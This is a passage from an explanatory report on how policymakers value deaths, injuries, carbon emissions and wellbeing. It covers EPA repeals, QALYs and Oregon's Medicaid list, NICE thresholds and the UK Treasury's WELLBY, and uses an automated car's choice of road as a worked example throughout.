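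That estimate excludes climate damage and harm from dirtier air. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a series of analyses published by Resources for the Future in 2026, explains that the EPA left out climate damage because the extra warming from the repeal would be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The EPA also credited the old standards with only the first two and a half years of each vehicle's fuel savings. It argued that buyers' dislike of the required technology cancels out most of the remaining savings.

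An effect too small to measure in a single decision can still be large across many decisions. Nobody could detect a pedestrian's extra 1 in 10 million risk of death by watching one trip, but a fleet that takes the fast road 100 million times should expect to kill ten more people. The same reasoning applies to emissions, as Resources for the Future argues against the EPA.

The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026, and a large group of states, cities and environmental organisations challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, reports in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* that most of them asked the court in July to pause the case so that the EPA could redo part of its analysis. Menton regards the request as a delaying tactic. Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) complained that by mid-August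 the court had not even set a timetable for written arguments on the substance.

In September the EPA repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants, effective 16 November. Mondaq's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) notes that the EPA based the repeal mainly on cost and technical feasibility. The agency proposed to remove the rest separately. Twenty-one states have sued over the repeal.

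### Considering an effect without pricing it

The EPA denies that it ignores health. Its press secretary, Brigit Hirsch, told reporters that the agency still considers the benefits of cleaner air and is only withholding a dollar amount while it reviews its methods, according to LAist's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*. This defense has some merit, because an official who reads that a rule will prevent many deaths can decide it is worth the cost without putting a price on each death. The law even requires the EPA to consider health alone when it sets national limits on air pollution, as Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* points out.

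Critics reply that an effect without a price counts as zero in the total, whatever officials intend. *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, from the Salata Institute, a climate institute at Harvard, gives the example of the Biden administration's limit on PM2.5. The EPA expected the limit to prevent at least 2,000 deaths in 2032 at a cost of about $590 million, or $295,000 per death. If the agency had overestimated the deaths tenfold, the 200 lives saved, valued at $13.7 million each, would still be worth $2.7 billion. The uncertainty is real, but the EPA could have expressed it as a range, and the benefits would have exceeded the cost at every plausible value. In a closer case, officials could have seen from the range that the figures did not settle the matter.

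The EPA's defence would not work for an automated car, because no official reviews its choice of road. If the car gave CO2 a weight of zero, it would take the fast road to save three minutes whether that added 2 kg of CO2 or 2 tonnes. Designers who distrust every available carbon price could set a separate limit on emissions or have the car consult a person in some cases.

### An estimate with the missing effects included

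In November 2026 Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell estimated the health effects that the EPA had left out, as part of the Resources for the Future series. They used one model of the car market and another of the electricity system, because electric cars move pollution from exhausts to power stations. Their baseline already included other recent repeals and rising demand for electricity, and they removed the standards step by step to see what each repeal added. They then used EPA software to estimate how changes in each county's air quality would affect deaths and illness.

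They found that the repeals, together with the EPA's proposed weakening of exhaust limits, would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. They valued the health losses from repealing the greenhouse gas standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion. With climate damage added, the losses were more than five times the cost savings and exceeded them by over $3.4 trillion.

Most of that difference is climate damage, so it depends on the disputed carbon price. The result for power plants does not, because the health losses alone were more than double the EPA's estimate of the savings. These are forecasts over 25 years, and the authors are not neutral. Hubbell co-wrote the critique of the EPA's January decision and helped found the consultancy that supplied the health modelling. But the model leaves out heavy trucks, which probably makes the total too low.

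In *The Biden EPA Punished Us with Mandates Based on Phony Catastrophe Scenarios*, Jayaraj argues that a carbon rule should get no credit for reducing soot, because other rules already limit soot and counting the same benefit twice is fraudulent. It would be double counting if two rules claimed the same reduction, but Fann and his colleagues count only the pollution that the repeals add to a baseline with other policies in place. That pollution makes people just as ill even if the repealed rule was aimed at carbon. Jayaraj's better point is that the EPA could regulate soot directly, perhaps at lower cost. That is a reason to compare the carbon rule with a soot rule, which requires a value for soot.

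### The two roads with carbon priced

At average occupancy, the fast road was ahead by $0.287 before counting CO2. It emits 2 kg (0.002 tonnes) more, so the two roads are equally good when a tonne of CO2 costs $0.287 ÷ 0.002, or about $143.

| Price per tonne | Source of the price | Cost of 2 kg | Better road |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Transport department since May 2025 | $0.00 | Fast |
| $7 | Top of the first Trump administration's range | $0.01 | Fast |
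| $51 | Biden administration, 2021 | $0.10 | Fast |
| $120 | EPA 2023, discounted at 2.5% | $0.24 | Fast |
| $190 | EPA 2023, discounted at 2% | $0.38 | Slow |
| $340 | EPA 2023, discounted at 1.5% | $0.68 | Slow |

A difference of half a percentage point in the discount rate is enough to change which road is chosen, even though nothing physical has changed. The margin is thinner than the table suggests because the EPA's carbon values are in 2020 dollars, while the prices for time and life are in 2024 dollars. Adjusting for inflation would raise the carbon values by roughly a fifth, bringing the $120 value almost exactly to the break-even price.

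The example also exaggerates how often a carbon price would matter to a planner that counts actual passengers. With one passenger, the car should take the slow road even at a carbon price of zero. With two, only a price above about $405 a tonne would change the choice, so a price of $190 leads to the same choice as zero in both cases. The price matters on trips where time and safety nearly cancel out, and a large fleet would make many of those.

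### Counting deaths instead of dollars

Bressler also calculated what he calls the mortality cost of carbon, the expected number of deaths from emitting one extra tonne, without converting those deaths to money or discounting them. His central estimate is 0.000226 deaths between 2020 and 2100 for each tonne emitted in 2020, or one death per 4,434 tonnes. That is roughly the lifetime emissions of three and a half Americans.

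For the 2 kg emitted on the fast road, that comes to 4.5 expected deaths in 10 million, against 1 in 10 million for the pedestrian. The emissions are therefore four and a half times as harmful as the added crash risk when measured in deaths, but less than a third as harmful when measured in dollars at $190 a tonne (38 cents against $1.37). If the car applied the transport department's VSL to the climate deaths without discounting them, the 2 kg would cost $6.19, and the car would need seven people aboard for the fast road to be the better choice.

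Part of the gap arises because the $190 and the count of deaths come from different models, which make different assumptions about emissions. But most of it remains when we use only Bressler's model, in which a tonne costs $258 and the 2 kg cost 52 cents. Adding deaths to that model raised the cost by $221 a tonne. At 4,434 tonnes for each death expected by 2100, that is about $980,000 per death, and the true figure is lower because the $221 also covers deaths after 2100. The pedestrian's death is valued at $13.7 million, at least 14 times as much.

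Some of the difference comes from income, because Bressler values every death at a world average and the transport department uses American wages. Much of the rest comes from when the deaths occur. A million extra tonnes in 2020 would cause about five deaths from 2046 to 2050 but 40 from 2096 to 2100, because each rise in temperature does more harm in a hotter world. Discounted at 2 percent a year, $13.7 million in 2098 is worth $3.3 million in 2026. Discounting reduces the figure less if the value of preventing a death grows with income over the century, as the transport department assumes when it updates its figure.

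The social cost of carbon is therefore unsuitable for a designer who wants the car to treat all deaths alike, wherever and whenever they happen. It counts a death in 2098, probably in a poorer country, for much less than one on the road outside. One can defend that decision, especially the part that reflects future wealth, but a designer who uses the $190 price adopts it without stating it. Bressler recommends publishing effects such as deaths in their own units alongside the money total, so that people can apply their own values.

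The number of deaths is very uncertain, and Bressler's range runs from −0.000171 to 0.000678 per tonne. At the low end the 2 kg would prevent 3.4 deaths in 10 million, since warming also reduces deaths from cold, and at the high end they would cause 13.6. He surveyed 100 studies but found only three good enough to base the estimate on. His central figure also assumes warming of 4.1 °C by 2100, and people who think that scenario too pessimistic have good reason to want a lower figure. If the world holds warming to 2.4 °C, 9,318 tonnes cause one death, and the 2 kg carry 2.1 expected deaths in 10 million, which is still twice the crash risk.

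Other omissions suggest that the true number is higher, since the estimate covers only temperature-related deaths and leaves out those from floods, hunger, infectious disease and war. The model also treats the world as a single region, so it cannot show where people die. Bressler, Moore and colleagues (2021) later produced estimates for individual countries in *Estimates of Country Level Temperature-Related Mortality Damage*.

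Counting deaths avoids the disputes over income and discounting, but it gives every early death the same weight. A frail man of 90 who loses a few months of life in a heatwave counts the same as a child of six killed by a car.

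## Health: counting injuries and deaths in quality-adjusted life years

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, distinguishes between those two deaths by counting the time each person loses. One QALY is a year in full health. Full health has a quality weight of 1 and death a weight of 0, so two years at a weight of 0.5 also make one QALY. The unit also covers injuries, which a count of deaths leaves out.

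### From a crash to a number of QALYs

To score an injury, an analyst identifies the health state it leads to and multiplies the drop in quality by the time the person spends in that state:

QALYs lost = (weight before − weight after) × years

The weights usually come from surveys. In 1990 researchers telephoned 1,001 people in Oregon and asked them to rate various health problems. On average, difficulty in walking because of a broken or paralysed leg was rated 0.253 below full health, and having to use a walker or a wheelchair under one's own control was rated 0.373 below. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces these results from a 1992 evaluation by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

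Suppose everyone starts in full health and a broken leg takes six months to heal. Suppose also that a 30-year-old would otherwise live 50 more years and an 80-year-old would live nine.

| Outcome | Calculation | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | 0.253 × 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Spinal injury at 30, wheelchair for life | 0.373 × 50 | 18.7 |
| Death at 30 | 1 × 50 | 50 |
| Death at 80 | 1 × 9 | 9 |

On these figures, a spinal injury at 30 causes about twice the QALY loss of a death at 80. If the injury also shortened the person's life by ten years, the loss would be 24.9 QALYs. Discounting narrows the gap between a death at 30 and a death at 80, because most of the years the younger person loses lie far in the future. At 3.5 percent a year, the loss is about 23.5 QALYs for the death at 30 and 7.6 for the death at 80.

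### Asking people what a health state is worth

In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks how many years of life a person would give up to be in full health. Suppose a woman thinks ten years in a wheelchair and eight years in full health would be equally good. The weight for living in a wheelchair is then 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8.

The standard gamble works like the choice between arriving late and risking a fatal crash, which set the utility of arriving late. The woman chooses between life in a wheelchair and an operation that will either cure her or kill her. If she finds the two equally good when the operation has a 90 percent chance of success, life in a wheelchair has a weight of 0.9.

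One person can sincerely give both answers. Dread of dying on the operating table can make them accept only a small risk, which raises the weight, while caring little about the last years of life can make them give those years up readily, which lowers it. Over 50 years, a weight of 0.8 implies a loss of 10 QALYs and a weight of 0.9 a loss of 5.

Both methods need long interviews with trained staff, according to *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the 1992 evaluation. The Oregon researchers instead asked people to rate conditions from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. Ratings are quick to collect, but people tend to exaggerate minor problems. *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) cites a survey about a pea-sized cyst on the hand that hurts mildly once a month. The average rating was 92, which makes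 the cyst about a twelfth as bad as death. Taken literally, curing 13 people of such cysts would do more good than saving the life of one person of the same age. In Oregon, constant stomach trouble took 0.370 off full health, almost as much as using a wheelchair did.

### Injuries as fractions of a death

Analysts at the US Department of Transportation use the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale to put each casualty into one of six classes according to their worst single injury. They then multiply the value of a statistical life (VSL) by a fraction set for that class, without estimating how long each victim would have lived.

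| Class | Current fraction | Value at a VSL of $13.7 million | Older fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 0.003 | $41,000 | 0.003 |
| 2 (moderate) | 0.047 | $644,000 | 0.044 |
| 3 (serious) | 0.105 | $1.44 million | 0.081 |
| 4 (severe) | 0.266 | $3.64 million | 0.201 |
| 5 (critical) | 0.593 | $8.12 million | 0.668 |
| 6 (not survivable) | 1 | $13.7 million | 1 |

The current fractions appear in the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). They come from research for the federal highway safety agency, whose analysts estimated the QALYs lost to each type of injury, divided them by the QALYs lost to a death and averaged the results within each class. These fractions exclude medical bills and lost work, which are counted separately. The older fractions come from *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, a federal analysis of a vehicle safety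 rule, and are ratios of total costs, including medical bills and lost work.

The difference can reverse a decision when a planner must choose between four class 4 injuries and one death. With the older fractions, the injuries count as 0.80 of a death, so the planner would accept them to prevent the death. With the current fractions, they count as 1.06 deaths, so the planner would accept the death to prevent the injuries.

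The classes mainly reflect the threat to life, which predicts lasting disability poorly. A ruptured spleen is typically in class 4 and a crushed hand in class 3, even though someone with a ruptured spleen may recover completely. A simple broken leg is usually in class 2, which counts it as 0.047 of a death. That is almost 19 times its share in the calculation above, which gave it a loss of 0.13 QALYs, compared with 50 for a death at age 30. The class average presumably includes many injuries that never fully heal.

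Injuries can also change the choice of road. In the earlier example, the fast road saves three minutes but adds a 1 in 10 million risk of killing a pedestrian, which costs $1.37. If it also adds a 1 in a million risk of a class 3 injury, that costs another $1.44. The total of $2.81 exceeds the $2.18 value of the time saved for two passengers, so the car should take the slow road even with two passengers.

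In an emergency, the car would have to predict the injuries itself. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) simulates a car that must hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians. In one run it brakes from 20 metres per second with ten metres left and still hits at 17.3 metres per second. The controller estimates the pedestrians' injuries from the impact speed and the occupants' injuries from how far the front of the car would crumple. It puts both on a common severity scale and steers towards the lower score. The scale doesn't include how many years a person lives with an injury.

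### Oregon's ranking of treatments

In 1987 the Oregon legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and planned to spend the money on prenatal care and on poor children. A seven-year-old boy with leukaemia died while his family was trying to raise $100,000 for a transplant. Two years later legislators set up a Health Services Commission to rank treatments. The state wanted to insure everyone below the poverty line and pay for this by covering fewer treatments.

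In May 1990 the commission produced a draft that ranked each treatment by its cost per QALY:

cost ÷ (improvement in quality × years the improvement lasts)

One entry was surgery for chronic middle-ear infection. Doctors estimated how patients would fare with and without it, and the weights came from the telephone survey. Average quality was 0.962 with surgery and 0.721 without, an improvement of 0.241. Over 69 years, that comes to 16.6 QALYs. The operation cost $1,500, or about $90 per QALY.

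The draft ranked dental caps about level with surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill. The commissioners rejected it before it reached the legislature. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, recall from their work on the plan that the ranking clashed with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not. Cheap treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatment for very serious diseases.

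Dividing by cost produced these rankings. Suppose a $40 dental cap yields 0.4 QALYs and a $4,500 operation that saves a life yields 45. Both cost $100 per QALY, so they rank equally, although the operation gives its patient over 100 times as many QALYs. They rank equally because spending $4,500 on about 112 caps would produce almost the same total gain.

The data were also poor. The commission used only rough cost bands, and its rating scale probably overstated the benefit of treating small problems. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the 1990 ranking and published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The correlation was higher (+0.39) for the 1991 list, which the commission drew up after dropping the formula. Oregon's draft was therefore a poor test of ranking by cost per QALY.

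Baron and Ubel suggest that people also focus less on cost when they look over a finished list. They asked 70 volunteers to rate 16 treatments with the costs shown, then showed each volunteer the ranking that followed from their own ratings. The volunteers tended to want expensive treatments moved up. The effect was weak, with an average correlation of 0.11, and 23 people changed nothing. Some commissioners may have believed, on reflection, that no number of dental caps outweighs a life. Better data would not resolve that objection, because it gives saving lives lexical priority.

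### The federal refusal

For its 1991 list, the commission sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 ranked categories. The top category held treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery. Within each category, the commission ordered the pairs by improvement in quality of life, then moved some by hand. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the federal health secretary, refused to approve Oregon's plan because it conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The plan used the 1991 list, which no longer ranked treatments by cost per QALY but still relied on the survey. Sullivan's department argued that people without a disability consistently underrate life with one, a pattern the commission had also noticed in the survey answers. Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect. But when the state replaced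 the survey values with a constant 0.5, more than 120 treatments moved at least 30 places and one moved 161. The department also objected that Oregon, without giving a medical reason, would pay for liver transplants for other forms of cirrhosis but not for cirrhosis caused by alcohol.

Oregon removed the survey. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the federal lawyers would accept only a treatment's cost and whether it prevents death as objective factors. The commissioners denied any bias but complied, and relied more on their own judgement for everything else. This eliminated the suspect weights but made the remaining ones harder for anyone outside the commission to check.

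In 2006 the commission adopted a new method. It scores each treatment on factors such as healthy life years and suffering, multiplies the result by a weight for the treatment's category, and uses cost only to break ties. The State of Oregon's *prioritization methodology* gives the management of chronic disease a weight of 75 and treatments for fatal conditions, such as surgery for appendicitis, a weight of 40.

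### A price for a QALY in England

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines are worth buying for the health service. Its committees compare each medicine with current treatment and divide the extra cost by the extra QALYs. A medicine that costs £9,000 more and adds 0.3 QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY.

Until 2026 NICE's standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) describes how committees used it. They could recommend a medicine below the lower figure, considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation for a medicine between the two, and treated anything above the upper figure as not cost-effective. In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000, which NICE now applies to new and ongoing appraisals. This was the first formal increase since NICE began work in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical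 Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*.

Ministers chose the new figures. NICE (2026) said in January that it could not change the threshold without a direction from the health secretary, and that elected governments should decide how much to spend. For appraisals that were waiting for the change, NICE planned to add £5,000 automatically to the highest cost per QALY its committee would accept. It expects to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. If the health budget does not grow to cover them, the money must come from other care, and total health will fall wherever that care would have produced a QALY for less than the new medicine does.

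The threshold also varies between patients. NICE can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for very rare diseases, because companies find it hard to develop and test medicines for so few people.

At £35,000 per QALY, a 1 in 10 million risk of death to a 30-year-old pedestrian costs 17.5 pence. A car using this price would take the fast road to save a lone passenger time worth $1.09, but at the US price of $1.37 for the same risk, it would take the slow road. Ministers set the £35,000 threshold to guide purchases from a limited health budget, so it is weak evidence of what a pedestrian would accept for being put at risk.

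### Whether a disabled person's life counts for less

US law restricts the use of QALYs in health care. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, from using a dollars-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule against denying care based on any measure that discounts the value of extending a disabled person's life. That year Oregon legislators also considered a bill, supported by Terdal, to ban QALYs from the state's list. These limits do not apply to the transport department, which still uses fractions derived from QALYs.

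To see the objection, suppose a man and a woman, both 30, face a risk of death, and the woman uses a wheelchair. With Oregon's weight of 0.627, her next 50 years count as 31.4 QALYs and his as 50. A car that minimised lost QALYs would expose her to a risk of 1.5 in 10 million rather than expose him to a risk of 1 in 10 million.

Defenders answer that QALYs measure health, not a person's worth. That is a good answer for choices between treatments that improve quality of life, since disabled people may gain the most from them. But it does not help the woman in the wheelchair, because the lower weight on her life years increases the risk she faces, whatever the designers intended.

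One remedy is to ask people who live with the condition. If wheelchair users' answers gave a weight of 0.9, saving her life would yield 45 QALYs. But preventing a spinal injury at 30 would then yield only 5 QALYs instead of 18.7, and a crash barrier that prevents such injuries would be harder to justify. With a weight of 1 she would count equally, but the barrier would appear to prevent no loss of quality of life.

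Another proposal, the equal value of life years, counts every year of added life at full weight, whoever lives it, and keeps the ordinary weights for changes in quality. Both 30-year-olds then count for 50. But this method is inconsistent. Suppose one airbag saves a passenger's life but leaves him paralysed, and a better one saves him unhurt. Both score 50, because each adds 50 years of life. If a second device is added to the first airbag and prevents the paralysis, it adds another 18.7, for a total of 68.7, even though the passenger is no better off than with the better airbag.

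Severity weights count a QALY for more when it goes to someone in very poor health. NICE multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition takes away a large part of a patient's future health. Severity weights would partly answer the complaint about dental caps, but they do not close the gap between the two 30-year-olds, because both face death and get the same multiplier. Weighting also gives up some total health, since 10 QALYs at a weight of 1.7 count for more than 16 at a weight of 1. Two patients on either side of a cut-off can get quite different weights although their conditions are almost equally severe.

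The transport department avoids the problem for deaths by giving every death the same value. But it still values injuries as fractions of a death, and bases those fractions on QALYs, so someone paralysed in one crash and later killed in another adds the equivalent of 1.593 deaths to its total.

### Whether age should count

A single value per death also doesn't account for how long the victim would have lived. A value of $13.7 million comes to $274,000 for each of the 50 years that a 30-year-old loses, and $1.5 million for each of the nine years that an 80-year-old loses. Some people find it unfair to count the two deaths equally, because the younger person has had so much less life. Others think that old people have the same claim to protection however few years they have left.

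The EPA tried a compromise in its analysis of Clear Skies, President George W. Bush's plan to cut pollution from power plants. In an alternative estimate, it valued the death of someone over 70 at 37 percent less than that of a younger person. Fine particles kill mostly older people, and if four in five victims are over 70, the discount removes about 30 percent of the value of the deaths prevented. Opponents called it the "senior death discount", and in May 2003 Christine Todd Whitman, who headed the EPA, said the agency would stop using it.

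The discount was based on survey evidence that older people would pay less for safety, but other studies contradicted this. Later in 2003 the White House budget office told agencies not to adjust the VSL for age, in the version of Circular A-4 that is now back in force. It let them count life years as well, and suggested that each year might be worth more to older people, who face greater health risks and may have savings to spend.

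In an automated car, a score based on life years would require guessing each pedestrian's age from camera images, and one based on QALYs would also require guessing any disability. Pickering and Burnham avoid both guesses by holding age fixed and treating everyone in the collision as equally valuable, although they list age among the main influences on whether a pedestrian survives.

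## Wellbeing: the UK Treasury's value for a point of life satisfaction

A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a difference of one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. It counts anything that changes how satisfied people are with their lives, so it can include the effects of a tedious journey or a noisy street. A QALY counts these only if somebody becomes ill as a result.

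Since 2021 the UK Treasury has valued a WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. A car that scored the two roads in WELLBYs could well take the slow one, even though the fast one scored better in dollars. The result depends on how unpleasant travel is and how much wellbeing is lost when someone dies, and there is little evidence on either.

### The survey question

The scale comes from the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), the Office for National Statistics has asked this question since 2011 in a survey that samples more than 300,000 adults a year. The survey leaves out people in care homes and prisons, many of whom may have low life satisfaction.

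Interviewers don't ask how far a noisy road or a lost job has lowered someone's score. Researchers estimate that with a regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit everyone's answers:

life satisfaction = a + b₁ × ln(income) + b₂ × unemployed + b₃ × noise + … + error

Here a is a constant, and each b is the number of life satisfaction points associated with one factor when the other measured factors are equal. "Unemployed" and "noise" equal 1 for people they apply to and 0 for everyone else. Income enters as a logarithm because an extra £1,000 is associated with a bigger rise in satisfaction for a poor person than for a rich one.

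Among the British results that HM Treasury lists, unemployed people score 0.46 points lower than people in work, on top of any effect of the lost wages. Daytime aircraft noise above 55 decibels is associated with a score 0.15 points lower, and roadworks within 500 metres with a score 0.026 points lower for a month. People with no health problems average about 8, while those who call their health very bad average about 5. The Scottish Government has used the WELLBY to value a person's move from unemployment into work.

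When two groups differ in life satisfaction, the factor being studied may not be the cause. HM Treasury illustrates this with an imaginary study in which people with shorter commutes are more satisfied. Confident people may be more likely to ask to work from home and may be more satisfied anyway, so the shorter commute might explain none of the difference. Following the same people for years helps, because their confidence probably changes less than their commutes do. But people whose commutes change have often changed jobs or moved house too, which could also affect their satisfaction.

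Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but few have measured life satisfaction, and their results can be imprecise. In a trial of resilience lessons in schools, pupils' satisfaction rose by an estimated 0.182 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.001 to 0.735. After also allowing for uncertainty in the value of a WELLBY, HM Treasury estimated the benefit per pupil at between £10 and £11,760 a year.

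### How the Treasury reached £13,000

HM Treasury took the low end of its range from the price the government already used for health. A QALY was worth £60,000 in 2014 prices, which became £70,158 in 2019 after adjustment for inflation and economic growth. Someone with no health problems scores about 8, and HM Treasury assumed that a state as bad as death would score 1. One QALY is then worth seven WELLBYs:

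£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023

The high end comes from the link between income and satisfaction. One study found a weight of 1.25 on the logarithm of income, using a satisfaction scale from 1 to 7. HM Treasury multiplied this by 11/7, because the 0 to 10 scale has 11 possible answers and the other has seven, and got 1.96. With a logarithm, an extra pound adds 1.96 ÷ income points, so the price of a whole point is income ÷ 1.96. At average earnings of £30,673:

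£30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649

HM Treasury rounded the two results to £10,000 and £16,000 and recommended the midpoint.

Both ends of the range depend on assumptions that could have been different. A scale from 1 to 7 has six steps and one from 0 to 10 has ten, so the multiplier should arguably be 10/6 instead, which would lower the high end to about £14,700. If a state as bad as death scored 2, the low end would rise to about £11,700. An independent study gives some support to the low end. It found that a one-off loss of about £9,000 (£10,246 in 2019 prices) reduced life satisfaction by one point for a year.

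Analysts have to update the £13,000 for growth in prices and in real GDP per person before they use it. The formula is like the US transport department's for the VSL, but the exponent is 1.3 instead of 1.0, so the value of a WELLBY rises faster than incomes.

The February 2026 edition of the Green Book defines the WELLBY and refers officials to the supplementary guidance for its value. In June, an MP asked whether the Treasury would update that guidance. Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor, cited the 2021 guidance and the February edition but announced no new value (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). The manual's page on the government website (HM Treasury, *The Green Book*, 2013) lists another update on 28 October 2026, which changed the approach to discounting. So the £13,000 still appears to be the official figure.

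### What a flood costs in WELLBYs

Anglian Water, a water company in the east of England, commissioned a study of flooding and roadworks for the 2019 review of water prices. Researchers matched answers to the national survey with records of incidents and compared people who were affected with people who were not. HM Treasury then used the results to show how its WELLBY values work. The last column gives values from a separate survey of what customers would pay.

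| Type of flood | Change in satisfaction | Value per property in WELLBYs at £13,000 | Range | Value from payment survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | −0.273 for 3 months | £42,172 | £33,000 to £52,000 | £32,869 |
| Sewage inside the home | −0.508 for 6 months | £145,220 | £112,000 to £179,000 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the home | −0.041 | £16,375 | £13,000 to £20,000 | £7,200 |

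The two methods rank the floods in the same order, but the WELLBY values are higher every time. HM Treasury suggests that this may be because the payment survey asked people about reducing an imaginary risk, whereas the satisfaction scores came from people who had experienced a flood. If so, the WELLBY values are too high for a scheme that only makes floods less likely, unless analysts multiply them by the probability of a flood. The researchers also acknowledged that an unmeasured factor might explain part of the fall in satisfaction.

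The values per property are surprisingly large. Losing 0.508 points for six months is 0.254 WELLBYs, or £3,302 for one person. The table gives 44 times as much per property, presumably because the study counted many neighbours for each flooded home. If so, the number of people assumed to be affected matters far more than the choice between £10,000 and £16,000 per WELLBY.

### The two roads in WELLBYs

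At average occupancy, the fast road saves three minutes for 1.52 people and adds a 1 in 10 million risk that a pedestrian dies. At the dollar prices, it is better by 29 cents before counting carbon. To score the same roads in WELLBYs, we need to know how much worse travelling is than what the occupants would otherwise be doing, and how much life satisfaction the pedestrian would lose by dying. The inputs here are illustrative.

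The slow road adds 3 × 1.52 = 4.56 person-minutes of travel. If travel feels one point worse than the alternative, the delay loses about 8.7 millionths of a WELLBY, since a year has 525,600 minutes.

To value the death we also need a neutral point, the level of satisfaction at which a further year of life counts as neither good nor bad. If the pedestrian would have lived another 40 years at a satisfaction of 7.5, and we set the neutral point at 1, as the Treasury did, her death loses 40 × (7.5 − 1) = 260 WELLBYs. A 1 in 10 million risk of it is then an expected loss of 26 millionths of a WELLBY. The slow road is better by about three to one, and counting its lower emissions would increase that ratio.

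Other inputs are just as easy to defend, and some of them favour the fast road.

| Travel feels worse by | Neutral point | Cost of delay on the slow road | Cost of risk on the fast road | Better road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 8.7 millionths | 26 millionths | Slow |
| 2 points | 1 | 17.4 millionths | 26 millionths | Slow |
| 1 point | 5 | 8.7 millionths | 10 millionths | Slow |
| 2 points | 5 | 17.4 millionths | 10 millionths | Fast |

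The choice reverses only when both changes are made. Preventing a death is worth about 2.3 million hours of travel with the inputs in the top row and 438,000 hours with those in the bottom row. The US transport department's figure of 628,000 hours falls between them.

Discounting makes the result less robust. HM Treasury discounted future wellbeing at 1.5 percent a year for the first 30 years, a lower rate than it would use for money, because a point of satisfaction is meant to be worth the same however rich people become. If that rate applies for all 40 years, the 260 WELLBYs fall to about 194, and the slow road is still better. But if the neutral point is 5, the expected loss from the risk falls to 7.5 millionths of a WELLBY, so the fast road is better even when travel is only one point worse.

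The calculation also leaves out the grief of the pedestrian's family, which could add a good deal to the cost of the risk.

### Whether every point is the same size

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 7 to 8. HM Treasury acknowledges that studies of wellbeing typically make this assumption, but nothing in the survey question ensures that it holds. People may keep 9 and 10 for exceptional lives, which would make the top steps larger than those in the middle. They may also have little idea what the bottom of the scale means. In a small British study of the neutral point, respondents found very low scores hard to imagine.

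The assumption makes fairly little difference in the route example. If each step below 5 were worth twice as much as each step above it, the pedestrian's death would be a loss of 10.5 units a year instead of 6.5. The loss from the delay would not change, because the delay happens near the top of the scale, so the slow road would be better by a wider margin. If the steps above 5 were worth twice as much instead, the loss would be 17.4 millionths from the delay and 36 from the risk, so the slow road would still be better.

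The assumption that every one-point step is equal matters more when the people affected start from different levels. A scheme that lifts a thousand people from 7 to 8 gets the same number of WELLBYs as one that lifts a thousand from 3 to 4. If the lower step is larger, the total undervalues help for the unhappiest people.

### Whether two people's answers mean the same

The WELLBY also assumes that a point means the same for everybody. The theory of individual choice offers no way to compare one person's gains with another's, but the WELLBY compares them by taking people's answers at face value. Two people who feel the same may answer 6 and 8 because one is more reserved. Comparing each person's answers over time removes this kind of difference, since a steady habit of answering low lowers the earlier and later scores equally.

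Comparing a person with herself doesn't help if some people use a wider range of the scale than others. Someone who uses only the answers from 4 to 8 has four points to cover everything that could happen to her, while someone who uses the whole scale has ten. A loss that lowers the second person's answer by one point would lower the first person's by only 0.4.

Answers also change with the way interviewers ask the question. HM Treasury advises against comparing scores from telephone and face-to-face interviews, because the Office for National Statistics found significant differences between them. Earlier questions can also influence the answer by drawing attention to a particular topic. To measure differences in how people use the scale, researchers can ask everyone to rate the same imaginary person's life. Since everyone has the same facts, any disagreement comes from their standards or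 their use of the numbers.

Many of these differences cancel out in large averages, but not if they are correlated with the thing being valued. For example, if people in poor districts tend to avoid low scores, a regression will understate the harm of living there.

### Getting used to an injury

People adapt to many changes, so a loss of satisfaction can fade. HM Treasury cites studies that found adaptation to divorce and to needing regular medical treatment. But people tend to adapt little to things that keep drawing their attention. Research has found no adaptation to noise, and unemployed people's satisfaction stays low for as long as they are out of work.

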